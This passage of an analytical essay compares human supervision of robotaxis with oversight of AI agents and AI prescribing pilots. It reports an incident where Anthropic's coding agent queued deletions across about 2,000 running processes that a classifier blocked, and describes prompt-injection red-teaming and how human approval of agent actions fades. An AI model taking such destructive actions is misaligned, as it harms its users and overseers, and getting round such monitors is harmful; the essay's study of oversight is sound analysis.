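Supporters of a fixed requirement for a human supervisor have three good reasons. First, a person with a legal duty can be questioned afterwards, unlike a car. Second, someone must be able to stop or move the machine when it cannot interpret an officer's instructions. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle got stuck close to a grass fire near Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor,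 Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). Third, companies are under pressure to cut staff, and the public can't see how far they have cut.

Capping the number of cars per supervisor also limits how long any car could wait for help. If every car asked at once and each answer took half a minute, the last car would wait 90 seconds with three cars per supervisor and about 21 minutes with 43.

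One objection to the proposed ratio is that it was not based on any measurement of how often cars need help, and it would have stayed the same if requests fell by 90%. The ratio may partly have been meant to protect jobs, since the service workers' union SEIU California sponsored the bill and the law's findings mention displaced transport workers. A legislature may reasonably want to protect jobs, but it should then defend the rule on that ground.

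The strongest evidence against requiring a set ratio of supervisors to vehicles is how often a person was present and made no difference. Cruise's remote staff did not prevent the dragging in San Francisco, and Coco's did not prevent the train collision in Miami. The assistant in Novi gave a wrong answer while handling only one car. In Wuhan, the connection seems likely to have failed, in which case even one officer per car could have done little.

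The San Francisco power cut is the best argument for requiring a minimum ratio of assistants to vehicles, because Waymo did have too few assistants. It also shows why a required response time is the better rule. The city's dispatchers made only 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, so two or three people reserved for those calls could probably have answered nearly all of them within 30 seconds. Waymo could have done this with a separately staffed line, without hundreds more assistants.

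Under a response-time limit, the number of staff a company needs also rises or falls with how often its cars ask for help, so the legislature doesn't have to revise a staffing requirement as the technology improves. Lawmakers can also build a review into a stricter rule. A 2024 California bill, described in California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), would have required a safety operator inside every heavy autonomous vehicle and a report on the technology's performance by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever came later, but the governor vetoed it.

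California's 30-second limit for answering calls does not ensure that companies clear blocked streets. The rule had been in effect for three days when Waymo's cars jammed the streets around San Francisco's waterfront on the Fourth of July.

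## Software agents and the example set by robots

Software companies are also removing human supervision from some work. An AI agent is a program that can act through tools, such as by running code, sending messages or issuing prescriptions. Early coding agents asked a person to approve each step, and their makers are now replacing much of that approval with automated checks and later review. The robotaxi example supports this change for work that a person can pause and undo, which includes most coding, but it gives much less support for sending messages or prescribing medicine.

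Researchers already sort agents much as J3016 sorts cars. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, cites a scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) with five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. The study also cites Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. The comparison with cars is loose in that engineers design a car for Level 4, whereas a user can switch a coding agent from step-by-step approval to almost none with a keystroke.

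### Utah's prescribing pilots

The closest software equivalent of robotaxi companies' staged removal of drivers is a medical pilot in Utah. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to prescribe for acne, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

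1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that an AI is already prescribing for some patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, a limit similar to a robotaxi's operational design domain.

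In the first stage, a physician can intervene as a safety driver can, but has more time to do so. The second stage is a bigger change than it looks, because a physician who reviews a prescription afterwards can only limit the harm, and the patient may already have been using the cream for days.

The number of patients is also small. If the AI made no serious mistake with the first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule used earlier for robotaxi deaths. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the upper limit would be 0.6%. A dangerous circumstance that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of turning up among the first 500.

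An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for $4 each. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then review a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore. A single bad prescription then has about a 10% chance of being reviewed, but if the software repeats the same mistake 22 times, the chance that physicians review at least one of them is about 90%. Sampling therefore works well for finding systematic faults but does little to protect an individual patient.

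Dinsmore's main legal concern is that the software makes clinical judgements the law reserves for licensed professionals, so the companies need an agreement with the state. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day with *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

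The Nolla contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Nolla must report to the state, and state-vetted auditors can examine its data with patients' identities removed. Markey could not get comparable access to robotaxi companies' remote operations.

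Nolla has the same commercial reason as 1X to make human work temporary. Its service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour, that price pays for about two minutes of the physician's time, with nothing left for other costs.

### From approving commands to automated checks

Makers of coding agents have moved faster, and without a regulator setting the stages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action by default. In the February study, new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's stop.)

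Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. No robotaxi company has published comparable figures over time.

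The software also stops to ask questions, much as a Waymo car does. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, but the study can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

In August 2026 Anthropic largely replaced step-by-step approval in Claude Code with a classifier, a separate automated check that examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps in late October.

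The main argument for the change is that people had stopped reading what they approved. Users accepted 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent put to them. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the testers saw a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared their answers with the classifier's. The published totals give this breakdown:

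| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the person would have added very little. People refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. Their attention also faded, with refusals falling from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

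The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own database was at risk. The company also benefits when its agent runs for longer. But the gap is so wide that more careful users would probably not close it.

A second comparison, from real use, is weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes switching to manual checks whenever a session touches live infrastructure. This habit alone would make manual sessions look worse.

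Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constant requests for approval don't work. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that the classifier would have let through 11% of dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A testing company hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

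The closest link between the two industries is Nuro, a self-driving company that also took part in Markey's inquiry. According to Vorwerck, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a similar system for coding agents before the classifier existed. A small model approved the roughly 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person, much like remote assistance for a car. Zhou now uses Anthropic's version for all coding work, often with three or four sessions at once, and has left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

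Zhou still manually reviews any comments the agent writes on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, likewise set up the agent to ask before sending messages or emails.

### What the EU and Britain ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As set out in European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

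- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

The last requirement resembles SAE's minimal risk condition and raises the same question of what counts as safe.

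Article 14 does not apply yet. Under amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems on sale before the relevant date are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay came partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

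An ordinary coding agent is not on the list of sensitive uses. An AI that prescribes medication would probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date. Humanoid robots will probably have to meet the same requirements, because under the amendments the Commission must add those requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

The Act also leaves open how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. It could be measured as in Anthropic's experiment, by inserting a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it. A company whose staff refused 13.6% of such requests would have very little oversight, even with a person in the loop.

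Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on 30 November 2026, saying that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute had just told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations". In the exchange he transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the MP Liam Byrne was most concerned about companies using AI to improve AI with nobody in the loop.

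Approving every step is neither necessary nor sufficient for staying in control. A House of Lords Library briefing describes how people could lose control passively if they stopped exercising proper oversight. Users who accept 97% of requests may already be losing control this way on a small scale.

### Five tests of the comparison

Stopping is usually easier for an agent than for a robot. A coding agent that waits all night for an answer leaves the code as it was, while a robotaxi waiting at a dark junction can hold up an ambulance. But some jobs are dangerous to leave half done. In one case inside Anthropic, the company's agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier caught the commands before they ran, but a person who stopped the agent halfway through could not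 have recovered what it had already deleted. Pausing can also be unsafe in medicine. An acne patient can wait for a doctor, but someone whose prescription renewal stalls may run out of a medicine they need every day.

Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than mistakes on the road. Programmers can restore earlier versions of their files, but nobody can undo dragging a pedestrian. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic found that only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight such actions on average. The estimate is also based on judging each action separately. Even if every edit to a program is reversible, customers may lose money before anyone notices a fault. Zhou and the manager at Garner Health draw the line in a sensible place, since nobody can take back a message once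 someone has read it.

Outsiders can count a robotaxi's failures much more easily than an agent's. Robotaxi crashes go into federal reports, and bystanders film stranded cars. A coding agent's mistake usually stays inside one company, where it may surface months later as an ordinary bug attributed to a programmer. Nearly all the usage figures above come from the company that sells the agent, which can't see what customers do with the results. From December 2027, some makers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but this requirement won't cover most coding. Utah is stricter with Nolla than anyone is with coding agents. Home humanoids are more like agents than robotaxis in this respect, because their failures also happen in private.

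Agents and robotaxis can both fail in large numbers at once. The San Francisco power cut overwhelmed the single pool of assistants that the robotaxis shared. Coding agents have no central queue to overload, because each user answers their own agent's questions. But the agents share a model and a classifier, so a bad update, or an attack that works on one copy, could affect thousands of companies before anyone notices the pattern. An attacker could also choose the timing, which is random in a power cut. Willison has predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, meaning a catastrophe that follows from risks people had learned to live with, though he hopes to be proved wrong. The risk of simultaneous failure is therefore harder to manage for agents than for robotaxis. Prescribing falls between the two, since a fault in Nolla's AI would reach every patient with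 the same unusual condition until a physician caught it in a sample.

People have far more time to judge an agent's work than a robot's. A safety driver has a second or two and a remote assistant has perhaps half a minute, but a programmer can study a proposed change for an hour. The extra time helps only if people use it, and the experiment suggests that they don't when the questions are frequent and nearly always harmless. The same users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of plans, so they did use their judgement on questions that seemed worth it. The Waymo's question about the school bus in Austin was more like a permission request than a plan, because it called for a quick yes or no with little context.

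This suggests that agent companies should ask people less often and about larger decisions, and that robotaxi companies should check how well their assistants handle quick questions. The robotaxi companies could mix in recorded scenes with known answers, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Utah could run the same kind of test on the physicians who check Nolla's prescriptions before relying on a weekly sample.
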